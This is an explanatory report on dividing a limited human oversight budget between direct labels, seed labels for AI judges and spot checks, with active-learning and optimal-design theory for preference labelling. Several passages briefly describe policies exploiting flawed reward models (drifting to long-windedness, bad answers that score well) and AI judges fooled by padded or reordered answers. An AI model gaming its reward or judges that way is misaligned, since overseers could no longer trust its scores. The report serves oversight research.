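# Spending a fixed human oversight budget between direct labels and training AI judges

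## What can a scarce human judgment be used for?

Human oversight of AI means people judging what AI systems produce, such as whether an answer is correct, which of two summaries is better, or whether a code change is safe to merge. A widely used model may produce millions of answers a day, and people can read very few of them. A developer therefore has an oversight budget, a fixed amount of money or working time for human judgments, and has to decide what to use each judgment for. In *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, Singh (2026) reviews the common ways of fitting AI systems to human goals, from hand-written rules to large sets of recorded preferences, and concludes that all of them depend on human input that is limited and hard to scale.

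In this report, a human label is one person's judgment of one item, and an AI judge is any model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person. AI judges are much cheaper than human labels, but nobody knows how often an AI judge is wrong until people have judged some of the same items.

### From people's choices to a trained model

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun describe in statistical terms in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example answers written by people. Good examples take a long time to write, and for something like tone there may be no single right answer to copy, but most people can still say which of two answers they prefer. So the developer samples two answers to the same prompt, a person picks one, and the developer fits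 a reward model to many such choices. The reward model is usually the language model with a new final layer, and it takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the reward model is only an approximation and a policy that drifts far enough can produce bad answers that score well.

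The link between choices and scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, the probability that a person picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 will pick A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, since only the gap matters. A gap of 3 raises it to 95 in 100. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. In this example, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person picks A, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if they pick B. When they pick B, the fit moves the two scores closer together or reverses them.

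Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. In the derivation Liu and colleagues give, the best policy under the penalised objective is the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward, then rescaled to sum to one. Rearranging this gives an answer's reward as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The developer can then replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula with the log-ratios and fit the policy to people's choices in one step.

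The choice between plain DPO and a reward model matters for a budget because DPO learns only from pairs labelled by people, while a reward model can score answers that no person has seen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) points out that training the reward model separately from the policy lets labelled items train the reward model while unlabelled ones continue to improve the policy.

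### Reward models and prompted judges

Besides reward models, the other kind of AI judge is a prompted judge, a general language model that follows written grading instructions, sometimes with a few examples. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of prompted judges. It compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes by experts and 3,000 by members of the public, and found an agreement rate (the share of items on which judge and person give the same verdict) above 80%, about as high as between two people.

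They also found that GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time when they swapped the order of two very similar answers. Padding an answer with a reworded copy of its own list fooled GPT-3.5 in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. Those models are long obsolete, but researchers still take precautions against order effects. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, November 2026) collected 32 verdicts per pair from its labelling judge, with the order shuffled, and kept the majority.

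Once a prompted judge can compare answers, its verdicts can replace people's choices in training. Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues, 2022) was an early and influential version of this. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites it as evidence that written principles can replace continuous human judgment. AI feedback has since become routine. In his 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as Liu and colleagues' survey, Lambert reports that many teams new to the method skip human data altogether, and that the mix of human and AI preferences used to train the latest models is unknown.

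Banerjee and colleagues tested whether those teams are right to skip human data by comparing it with AI-made data at equal cost. They trained three open models of seven to eight billion parameters on preference data from one source or the other. The AI-made data produced most of its gain within the first few hundred dollars, then flattened out. Human data caught up on general helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. It never caught up on summarisation. This is strong evidence for AI feedback at small budgets, but the datasets differed in their prompts and answers as well as their labels, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the labeller. The results were also scored by another AI judge, which two of the authors checked by hand on 50 comparisons per task.

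### Direct labels, seed labels and spot checks

Those hundred comparisons are an example of a spot check, one of three uses for a human label. In a spot check, a person labels an item that the AI judge has already scored, to measure or correct the judge's error. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers, and people then label 200 of those answers, picked at random. The judge passed 160 of the 200, and the people pass 140. The judge's pass rate is ten percentage points too high on this sample, so 70% is a better estimate of the pass rate for the whole set than 80%.

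A direct label is a human judgment used without an AI judge in between. It can be training data, as when a developer runs DPO on human choices, or a test result. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of office work from 44 occupations, professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which, and their verdicts counted directly toward the model's win rate. Each model received nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total, and a comparison took over an hour on average.

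Seed labels are human judgments used to build an AI judge, which then labels many more items. They include the human choices used to train a reward model and the examples written into a prompted judge's instructions. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) argues for using scarce expert time this way, on difficult cases and in a form the AI labellers can use, instead of on bulk labelling. A later section covers how few labels a judge needs.

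The same human label can sometimes be used both to evaluate a model and to check an AI judge. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automatic grader and compared it with their experts. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. But a developer cannot count a judge's agreement with a label as evidence of accuracy if the judge was trained on that label, because training has already pushed the judge to match it.

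A developer decides separately which items people look at. They can draw items at random or choose those whose labels are likely to be most informative, which is called targeted labelling. Either method can be combined with any of the three uses, but the better choice depends on what the labels are for.

### Measuring a model is a different job from training it

Suppose a model's answers are acceptable 90% of the time. With direct labels on 400 randomly chosen answers, a developer can estimate that rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Suppose the developer instead labels the 400 answers that look most doubtful, and people accept 60% of them. That 60% is accurate for those answers but badly underestimates the model's overall quality. To estimate overall quality from these labels, the developer would need to know how likely each answer was to be picked and reweight accordingly.

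Human judgments used for training may be most useful on doubtful items. In Liu and colleagues' statistical analysis, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that a person picks the first answer. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%, so with everything else equal, the closer comparison carries about five times as much information about the reward model.

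Different errors also matter for training and for evaluation. A reward model that scores every answer half a point too high does no harm in training, because only the differences between scores matter, but it distorts any count of answers that score above a fixed threshold. A reward model that gives extra credit for long-windedness may barely change the average score over ordinary answers, but a policy trained against it will drift towards long-windedness.

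When a reward model predicts 50% on a close comparison, the cause may be model uncertainty, which more labels would reduce. For example, if the model was trained on few questions about drug doses, some more labels would settle which answer people favour. But people may also differ. If half of them like a formal reply and half a chatty one, the prediction will stay at 50% even after a thousand labels. Predictive entropy (how unpredictable the next label is), one of the selection rules that Liu and colleagues list, is high in both cases. The variance of the estimated score gap shrinks as labels accumulate, so it is the better guide to where another label would help.

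Human judges often disagree. The two authors who checked the judge for Banerjee and colleagues agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of the summaries, where chance agreement would be about 50%. Some of this disagreement is carelessness. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each labeller a reliability factor, which multiplies the gap between the two answers' scores. At a gap of 1, a labeller with factor 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and one with factor 0.5 picks it only 62% of the time. The rest of the disagreement may reflect real differences in taste or values, in which case more labels won't settle whose preferences the reward model should represent, and somebody has to decide.

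### A limited budget, from 2016 to now

The question took its present form about ten years ago, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016). The paper describes a robot that cleans an office. The true objective is how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours, which is far too much to ask for after every cleaning. Checking for visible dirt is much easier but imperfect. The paper proposes stretching a "limited oversight budget" by combining a few evaluations of the true objective with many evaluations of an easier proxy, which can be given or learned. In the formal version, an agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, chosen either at random or by the agent, and should learn nearly as fast as if it had seen every reward. As a first experiment, the paper suggests showing the reward on a random 10% of attempts at a simple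 control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

This problem is called scalable oversight, and the term's emphasis later shifted. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. On that definition, the difficulty is that people cannot tell good work from bad. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, thinks this misses the more central case, in which an AI takes a great many actions and a person could understand any one of them given enough time, but that time is too expensive. For example, when people review an AI's code changes for hidden vulnerabilities, the developer must decide how much human labour to use per change, and that amount determines how subtle a problem the review can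 catch.

Shlegeris grants that some actions could be too subtle for people to judge even with a whole project's budget, at which point the distinction disappears. No way of dividing the budget will help when people would get the answer wrong however long they looked. But his argument is about early powerful models that are not much smarter than people, and it seems right for those models.

He separates two ways that oversight of a given quality can fall short. Throughput is too low when the budget yields too few labels. Latency is too high when labels arrive so late that an agent sits idle waiting for a review, or training moves on without them. Lambert describes this delay for preference labels, which help most when they are on-policy, meaning that they are given on answers from the current model. A small contract with a labelling company, at around $500,000, delivers data in weekly batches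 over about six weeks, and data that a team cannot promptly use in training often goes stale.

### The running case, and real prices

The following sections use one invented case. A human label costs $5, an AI judge's label costs 5 cents, and the budget is fixed at $10,000. That pays for 2,000 human labels, 200,000 AI labels, or a mix of the two, for example 1,000 human labels and 100,000 AI labels.

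The 100-to-1 cost ratio between human and AI labels is realistic for ordinary work. Banerjee and colleagues put a human-labelled pair at about $1.30 and an AI-made one at 1 to 2 cents, including the cost of generating the answers. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech labelling, reported 8.3 cents and 0.1 cents. But the gap can be much smaller: *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimated about 36 cents per example for a top commercial model reading at length, close to the 41 pence for three crowdworkers.

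Expert labels cost more. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job site's own count, gave a median advertised rate of $90 an hour on December 4, 2026 for mathematics and science work open to US residents. At that rate, $5 pays for three minutes and twenty seconds of work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (October 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. At $400 an hour, $10,000 would pay for fewer than 25 labels if an attorney took as long per comparison as the GDPval graders did.

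## How many labels can be saved, in theory, by choosing what to label?

Suppose people accept an AI system's answers up to a certain length and reject every longer one, and a developer wants to find the cut-off. The developer ranks the answers from shortest to longest on a scale from 0 to 1, so a guess 0.01 away from the true cut-off misjudges 1% of them. If people label randomly chosen answers, the developer learns only that the cut-off lies between the longest answer they accepted and the shortest one they rejected. It takes about 370 labels to have a 95% chance that both of these answers are within 0.01 of the cut-off. A developer who guesses the middle of the gap needs about 150 labels for the same chance that the guess is within 0.01.

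Binary search needs seven labels. Someone judges the answer in the middle of the range, which rules out half of the range, and then judges the answer in the middle of what remains. Seven halvings leave a range of 1/128, or about 0.008. At $5 a label, binary search costs $35 and 370 random labels cost $1,850. For an error of 0.001, binary search needs ten labels and random labeling needs about 3,700.

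Statisticians call targeted labelling "active learning" and compare methods by label complexity, the number of labels needed to reach a stated error ε. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of finding a cut-off on a line, where label complexity grows with 1/ε under random labelling but only with log(1/ε) under binary search. Much of the theory since the 1990s has been about how far this exponential saving extends to harder problems.

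### Why most problems save less

Now suppose people accept every answer except those in one narrow band of lengths, which holds 1% of the answers. The developer can't infer from one accepted answer whether people would accept longer or shorter ones, so each label no longer rules out half of the remaining answers. The developer may have to label about 100 answers to find one in the band. The same problem arises when an AI system fails only on one rare subject.

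Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, measure this difficulty with the star number. It is the size of the largest set of items in which the verdict on each item can be changed without affecting the others, by switching from one fixed starting rule, such as "accept everything", to some other rule. The star number is 2 for cut-offs and infinite for bands, because a band can be narrow enough to hold any single item alone. If every band must cover at least a tenth of the scale, the number drops to between 20 and 22. If the labels contain no mistakes, label complexity grows with log(1/ε) when the star number is finite and with 1/ε, the same as for random labels, when it is infinite.

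Linear rules, which add up weighted features and accept an item if the total is high enough, also have an infinite star number as soon as there are two features. That is bad news for reward models, whose last layer is linear. But the star number describes the worst possible collection of items, and real collections may be kinder. The disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, takes the actual collection into account. Take the best rule, h*, and gather every rule that differs from it on at most a share r of the items. Mark each item on which at least one of these rules differs from h*. The disagreement coefficient θ is the marked share divided by r, at whatever r makes the ratio largest. As *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) writes it,

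$$\theta = \sup_{r>0}\frac{\Pr(\text{some rule within } r \text{ of } h^{*} \text{ differs from it on } x)}{r}$$

For the cut-off, the rules within r of the best one lie up to r to its left or right, so they mark a stretch 2r wide and θ is 2. For the bands, if the best rule accepts everything, a band of width r could sit anywhere, so every item gets a mark and the ratio is 1/r. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) gives an upper bound of 1/ε on θ, and a value of order √d for linear rules on d features when the items are spread evenly in all directions. Under that assumption, θ would be of order 64 for linear rules on a last layer of 4,096 features, a common width.

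The coefficient controls the number of labels through a method that Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994. The developer keeps every rule that fits the labels so far, goes through new items, and pays for a label only when the surviving rules disagree. Once all the survivors are within r of the best rule, they disagree on at most θr of the items. Halving r takes about d/r new items, where d is now the VC dimension, the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible combination (for linear rules, about the number of features). Only a share θr of those items need labels, which makes θd labels per halving. Getting from 1 down to ε takes about log(1/ε) halvings, so the total is

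$$\theta\, d \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \quad\text{for targeted labels, against}\quad \frac{d}{\varepsilon} \quad\text{for random ones,}$$

leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, random labelling comes to 1,000. Targeted labelling comes to about 90 if θ is 2, but to 4,600 if θ is 100, in which case the guarantee is worth nothing. Targeting works, in other words, when good rules disagree only on a small share of items, which is also the intuition that *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) offers.

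### What disagreement among people does to the saving

So far some rule fitted every label. With human labels, even the best available rule will differ from some share η of them, and the aim becomes a rule with an error rate of at most η + ε. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford's A² algorithm of 2006 was the first general method with a proven advantage over random labelling in this setting, according to *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014). Hanneke then bounded its label complexity using θ, and later work improved the bound to roughly

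$$\theta\, d\left(\frac{\eta^{2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The logarithmic term remains, but the first term soon becomes much larger. If η stays fixed, halving the excess error requires four times as many labels, just as it does with random labels.

No targeted method can avoid this in general. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, proved that for any class of rules with finite d, there are items and labels on which every targeted method needs on the order of dη²/ε² labels. Random labelling needs dη/ε² on the same example. In their construction, one large group of identical items has an obvious label. The other items fall into d − 1 small groups, and people split almost evenly on each group, with a slight majority one way or the other. The only way to find a group's majority is to collect many labels from it. Targeted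 labelling therefore saves only the labels that random sampling would have used on the obvious group.

Suppose the irreducible error rate η is 25%, d = 10, and the target is to come within ε = 5 percentage points of the best rule. Leaving out constants again, random labelling comes to 10 × 0.25/0.0025 = 1,000 labels and targeted labelling to 10 × 0.0625/0.0025 = 250. The ratio is 1/η, which is fourfold however small ε gets. The actual saving may be smaller, because in the construction itself the obvious group holds just under half of the items when η is 25% and ε is small, so skipping it saves just under half of the labels.

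Error rates of 25% are realistic for human preferences. Two people who each depart from the majority view a quarter of the time will agree with each other on 62.5% of items, which is close to the 60% agreement between the two authors who checked summaries for Banerjee and colleagues. In the running case, a fourfold saving would make 2,000 well-chosen labels as useful as about 8,000 random ones. This would halve the excess error, for example from four percentage points to two, because excess error falls with the square root of the number of labels.

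For a long time nobody knew whether even this saving was possible for every class of rules. In the older bound, the disagreement coefficient θ multiplies the whole expression, so at η = 25% a θ of 4 cancels the gain completely. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, removed θ from the leading term, proving that every class of rules has a method whose leading term is smaller than that of random labelling by a factor of order 1/η. At η = 25% that factor is of order four, which constants could cancel in practice.

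### Why near-ties matter

Some causes of a 25% error rate are much easier to deal with than others. Suppose people split 75 to 25 on every answer, with the majority always on the correct side of the length cut-off. Binary search then still works if several people judge the answer at each step. A majority vote of 21 people is wrong about 0.6% of the time, so seven steps take 147 labels and succeed over 95% of the time. Making the error in the cut-off ten times smaller takes three more steps, while random labelling needs about ten times as many labels.

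This favourable case is called bounded noise, or Massart noise. It requires that on every item at most a share β of people, with β below one half, give the minority answer. *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2017) proves that under this condition the number of labels needed while going through n items grows with θ log n instead of n. In Hanneke and Yang's bounds, the noise contributes a factor of 1/(1 − 2β)², which is 4 at a 75–25 split and 100 at 55–45.

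Preference labels break the condition because two answers can be nearly tied. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the noise factor is 1.2 for a score gap of 3 and 4.7 for a gap of 1, but it is 400 for a gap of 0.1, where 52.5% of people pick the better answer. The gap can be arbitrarily small, since a model can always produce two answers that people like equally well, so no β below one half covers every pair. Binary search also runs into this problem because it tests lengths closer and closer to the cut-off, where people are probably almost evenly split. They are unlikely to all switch from accepting to rejecting at exactly the same length, so the share who reject probably rises gradually and passes 50% at the cut-off. At a split of 52.5 to 47.5, a majority vote as reliable as the one above needs about 2,500 people for a single step, more than the whole $10,000 budget can pay for.

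Near-ties matter less when they are rare. Hanneke and Yang also analyse this intermediate case, using a condition due to Tsybakov. Suppose the share of pairs within γ of an even split is proportional to γ, so that one-fifth as many pairs lie within one percentage point of 50% as within five. That should hold if score gaps are spread smoothly around zero. The label complexity is then of order ε^(−3/2) for random labels and 1/ε for targeted ones. At ε = 0.01, targeting reduces the number of labels needed tenfold, up to constants and logarithms, and the saving grows as ε shrinks. This result assumes that the best possible rule is among those the developer is fitting.

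The method achieves this saving partly by leaving the hardest items unresolved. It estimates how variable the labels are in each region and stops collecting them where they are too evenly split. A wrong verdict on a pair that people split 51–49 adds only two percentage points to the error rate on that pair, so it matters little to a developer who cares about average accuracy.

### Uncertainty sampling and its blind spot

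The simplest form of targeted labelling is uncertainty sampling. The developer fits a model to the labels so far, then asks people to label the items whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. For yes-or-no labels, this is the predictive-entropy rule that Liu and colleagues list. On the cut-off problem without noise, it amounts to binary search. It can keep requesting labels where people are evenly split, which is the opposite of what Hanneke and Yang recommend.

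It can also settle on the wrong rule permanently. Suppose the developer ranks answers by detail and fits a single cut-off, predicting that people will accept every answer above it. People reject the tersest 45%, accept the next 6%, reject the next 4% and accept the remaining 45%. The best cut-off is just above the tersest group and misjudges 4% of answers. But if the first doubtful answer that people check comes from the 4% group, they reject it, and the search moves up towards the most detailed answers. It stops at the boundary between the 4% group and the most detailed 45%, where the cut-off misjudges 6% of answers. All further labels come from around that boundary, so buying more of them will not correct the mistake.

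Beygelzimer and colleagues fix this by giving each item a probability p of being labelled, instead of deciding outright whether to label it. Each labelled item has a weight of 1/p in training, so an item with a one-in-five chance of being labelled counts five times. On average, the weighted sample matches the whole collection, even though doubtful items are over-represented among the labels. They set p according to how much the surviving rules' losses on the item can differ, and prove that the method converges on the best rule and never needs many more labels than random labelling.

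They also tried a simpler version on five standard datasets, using ten decision trees to stand in for the surviving rules. Its accuracy was about the same as with full labelling, or better, on four of the datasets and 0.8 percentage points lower on the fifth. It used 40% to 82% of the labels, a 1.2- to 2.5-fold saving. With error rates of 9% to 29%, a 1/η rule of thumb would have predicted roughly three- to elevenfold savings. The comparison is rough because the lowest achievable error on those datasets is unknown, but it is a reason not to treat the theoretical ratios as forecasts.

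### The information in one comparison

Active learning theory is about how many labels any method would need. Optimal design, an older branch of statistics, is about which measurements would give the most precise estimates of a specific model's parameters. For preferences, the model is usually Bradley-Terry with a linear score. Each answer has a vector of features φ and a score θ·φ, where θ now stands for the unknown weights. If z is the first answer's features minus the second's, the gap between their scores is z·θ. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this gap into p, the probability that a person picks the first answer.

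Let y be 1 if the person picks the first answer and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the probability of that choice is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to the weights works out to (y − p)z, because p changes with the score gap at a rate of p(1 − p), which cancels the denominators. The Fisher information of a comparison is the variance of this derivative. The only random part is y, whose variance is p(1 − p), so

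$$I = p(1-p)\, z z^{\top}$$

Here zzᵀ is the outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the ith feature difference times the jth. The total information is the sum of the information from each comparison, and its inverse approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights.

If two answers differ by one unit on a single feature, 100 comparisons at p = 0.5 carry 100 × 0.25 = 25 units of information, and the standard error of that feature's weight is 1/√25 = 0.2. At p = 0.95 they carry 4.75 units and the standard error is 0.46.

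That calculation holds the feature difference fixed, which overstates the case for close pairs. Two almost identical answers also give p = 0.5, but z is then close to zero and the developer learns almost nothing about the weights from comparing them. With one feature whose true weight is 1, the information is z²p(1 − p), which is 0 at z = 0 and 0.20 at z = 1. It peaks at 0.44 when z is 2.4 and people pick the better answer 92% of the time, and is still 0.41 at p = 0.95. So a lopsided comparison is close to ideal for learning how strongly people care about one quality. For a close comparison to be informative, the answers must differ a lot in ways that offset each other, such as when one is more accurate and the other is much clearer.

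### D-optimal design

With many features, the developer needs a single number to compare sets of pairs. D-optimality uses the determinant of the total information matrix. The region of plausible weights is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to one over the square root of that determinant, so maximising the determinant makes the region as small as possible. Take two unrelated features and 100 comparisons, each giving 0.25 units of information about one of them. An even split gives a determinant of 12.5 × 12.5, or about 156. A 90–10 split gives 22.5 × 2.5, or about 56, and the region is two-thirds larger than with the even split. If all 100 go to one feature, the determinant is zero and the other weight could be anything.

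A developer might care more about predictions than weights. G-optimality picks pairs to minimise the variance of the least certain prediction. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that D-optimality and G-optimality lead to the same design, provided the developer can divide labels among pairs in any proportions. The proof uses a value for each pair, which is p(1 − p) times the variance of its predicted score gap, scaled to a single label. Averaged over the labels in any design, this value equals d, the number of features, so its maximum is at least d. Moving a small share of the labels to one pair raises the logarithm of the determinant at a rate equal to that pair's value minus d. No such move can raise it at the D-optimal design, so no pair's value exceeds d and the maximum is as low as possible.

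The theorem guarantees that after n labels, the variance of the predicted gap on any pair is at most about d/(n p(1 − p)). With 10 features and 2,000 labels, the standard error on an evenly matched pair is at most about 0.14, or 3.5 percentage points of predicted preference. With 4,096 features and the same number of labels, the guarantee fails. Each comparison covers only one direction, so 2,000 comparisons leave at least 2,096 directions uncovered, and the determinant is zero whichever pairs the developer picks.

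Optimal design is also awkward to apply to preferences because the information in a pair depends on p, which depends on the weights the developer is trying to learn. The usual solution is to label in rounds, using the current estimate of p to choose each batch.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) apply this to neural reward models in *Reviving The Classics*. They treat the network up to its last layer as a fixed feature extractor and the last layer as the linear model. In each round, they compute the feature difference and predicted probability for every candidate pair, then look for the batch with the largest determinant. One variant adds the information from earlier batches, so that new labels cover directions the old ones missed. Another adds a constant along the diagonal, which keeps the determinant above zero and is equivalent to a prior belief that the weights are moderate.

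Trying every possible batch is impossible, so the method starts from the whole pool and scores each pair by how fast the determinant would fall as that pair loses weight. It keeps the pairs with the highest scores. This is quick, but it scores each pair against the whole pool rather than the rest of the batch, so it can select two near-copies of an informative pair. The paper also mentions the alternative of drawing pairs at random in proportion to their scores.

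The paper compares the method with simpler rules that each use part of the same formula. Entropy sampling uses only p, while a rule that maximises the determinant of the feature differences uses only z. Maximum-difference sampling, the opposite of entropy sampling, picks the pairs with the largest predicted score gap, which makes sense if the developer wants to find very good answers more than to rank ordinary ones. In the paper's experiments, classical design methods on the last layer were among the best and most stable.

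### Theorems about preference labels

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that choosing prompts at random can leave a model with a serious error even after many labels. Their example has N prompts with two answers each. The feature difference between the better and worse answers points in the same direction on every prompt except one, where it points 120 degrees away. The true weights point exactly halfway between these two directions, so the better answer scores higher by the same margin on every prompt. If random sampling misses the exceptional prompt, the fitted weights point in the common direction, and the reward model scores the wrong answer higher on that prompt.

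With 100,000 prompts and the running case's 2,000 labels, this has about a 96% chance of happening. The score gap in the example is 11.5, so nearly everyone would see that the chosen answer is worse. The paper's algorithm, Active Preference Optimization, always picks the prompt and pair whose predicted score gap is most uncertain. If its first label goes to an ordinary prompt, the second goes to the odd one, and two correct labels are enough to recover the right direction.

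How much this should worry a developer depends on whether they care about the worst-case loss or the average. Das and colleagues judge a policy by its worst prompt. Averaged over all 100,000 prompts, the loss in the example is about 0.0001 points of score, so random labelling does almost perfectly by that measure. The worst case is the right measure if a wrong answer to the odd prompt would help somebody make a weapon, but it mostly isn't for general helpfulness.

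They also prove that the worst-prompt gap under their algorithm shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T labels. The lower bound for random labelling applies only while T is much smaller than N, as they note. With enough labels, random sampling reaches the odd prompt too. The upper bound also contains a factor √κ, where κ is one over the smallest possible p(1 − p). With scores as far apart as in the example, κ is around ten billion, which makes the guarantee useless at any realistic budget. The algorithm does work in the example, but the proof is the direct argument about the second label rather than the general theorem.

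Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D- and G-optimal designs use labels on the wrong pairs. A wide margin of error in the estimated reward gap between two answers doesn't matter if the whole interval is on one side of zero, because the estimate already shows which answer is better. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3, plus or minus 2, and another has a gap of 0.2, plus or minus 0.5. A G-optimal method would label the first pair because its margin of error is wider, but Zhao and Jun would label the second because the sign of its gap is still in doubt. Their greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error and labels the pair with the largest result, which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

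They show the difference on a problem with d independent features, where each pair tests one feature. One pair is a near-tie with a small true gap g, and all the other gaps are 1. A G-optimal method spreads labels evenly until it settles the near-tie, which takes on the order of d/g² labels. The greedy rule finishes the easy pairs and then concentrates on the near-tie, which takes on the order of d + 1/g² labels in total. With 100 features and a gap of 0.1, the G-optimal method needs about 10,000 labels and the greedy rule about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The advantage depends on near-ties being rare. If all 100 pairs had a gap of 0.1, both methods would need about 10,000 labels.

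Zhao and Jun's main theorem covers a more elaborate algorithm. It bounds the number of labels in terms of the particular collection of pairs, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst collection. They also prove a lower bound that is within a constant factor of the bound's leading term. The factor is about 2.8 if no score gap exceeds 3 and about 19 if gaps go up to 5. But the algorithm requires people to label all the pairs from the main rounds again at the end, because the confidence intervals in the proof are valid only for pairs that the developer chose without looking at their labels. The greedy rule skips this relabeling, but they prove its advantage only for the example above.

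This reverses Hanneke and Yang's advice to leave the closest items alone, because the aims differ. Zhao and Jun want the right sign on every pair in the pool, so a near-tie counts as much as any other pair. In their example, about half of the 200 labels go to a pair where 52.5% of people prefer the better answer, though a policy that picked the other answer would leave people barely less satisfied overall. They argue that a reward model should capture fine differences and not just pick winners. But they leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the model that a developer trains with it, so it's hard to say whether near-ties are worth the money.

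### Assumptions that language models break

Both sets of preference theorems assume that scores are linear in features known beforehand and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Zhao and Jun also rule out exact ties. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) assumes a correct model too. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labels its algorithm needs is at most a polynomial in the number needed by the best possible method for the same problem. This is a strong result in theory, but a polynomial can be a square, so 100 labels for the best method could become 10,000.

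The first assumption to fail in practice is that the features are known. When a developer trains a whole reward model and not just its last layer, the features change every round, so a pair that looked informative under the old features may not be under the new ones. The developer can redo the calculation each round, but the proofs do not cover the changes in between. There are also often more features than human labels, as in the 4,096-feature case. Developers still train useful reward models with fewer labels than features, presumably because pretraining has left only a few directions that matter much for preferences, but none of these theorems predicts how many.

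The Bradley-Terry formula may not fit people's preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. The formula then requires 69% to prefer A to C. But if people weigh accuracy, tone and brevity differently, a majority may prefer C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Even the best available rule then has a fixed error rate, and the guaranteed saving is again a factor of order 1/η.

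A wrong model also does more harm under an optimal design than under random labelling. Suppose people rate answers of different lengths, and the developer assumes that ratings rise or fall with length in a straight line. The D-optimal design puts half of the labels on the shortest answers and half on the longest, because this gives the most precise estimate of the slope. If people like medium-length answers best and dislike both extremes equally, the fitted line is flat. The developer concludes with great confidence that length makes no difference, and has no labels on medium-length answers to reveal the mistake. Random labelling would give a less precise estimate of the slope, but some labels would fall in the middle and show the curve. For a similar reason, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave every item at least a 10% chance of a label in the decision-tree version of their method, no matter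 how closely the current rules agreed on its label.

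## Has targeted labelling reduced the human labels needed in practice?

Experiments on preference data for language models have found savings in labels ranging from tenfold to none. In nearly all of them, the labels came from an AI system rather than people. Comparing five ways of choosing pairs takes five sets of labels, each repeated several times to average out chance, and few research groups can afford to pay people for that many labels.

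### Early experiments

One of the first tests had mixed results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using comparisons of short video clips. They fitted several reward models (an ensemble) to the same labels and requested labels on the pairs of clips where the models' predictions varied most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

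An ensemble of reward models is useful because it can separate model uncertainty from disagreement among people. BALD, a standard score, takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. If half of the models predict a 90% chance that people prefer the first answer and the other half predict 10%, the score is 0.53 bits. If every model predicts 50%, the average prediction is still 50%, but the score is zero.

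Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, found that BALD by itself needed as many labels as random choice to predict people's choices equally well. They took about 93,000 stored human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, hid the labels, and revealed them in batches chosen by each selection rule. Gleave and Irving had reported a similarly disappointing result in 2022. Part of the problem was that BALD scores each pair separately, so near-copies of an uncertain pair all score highly. Only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct.

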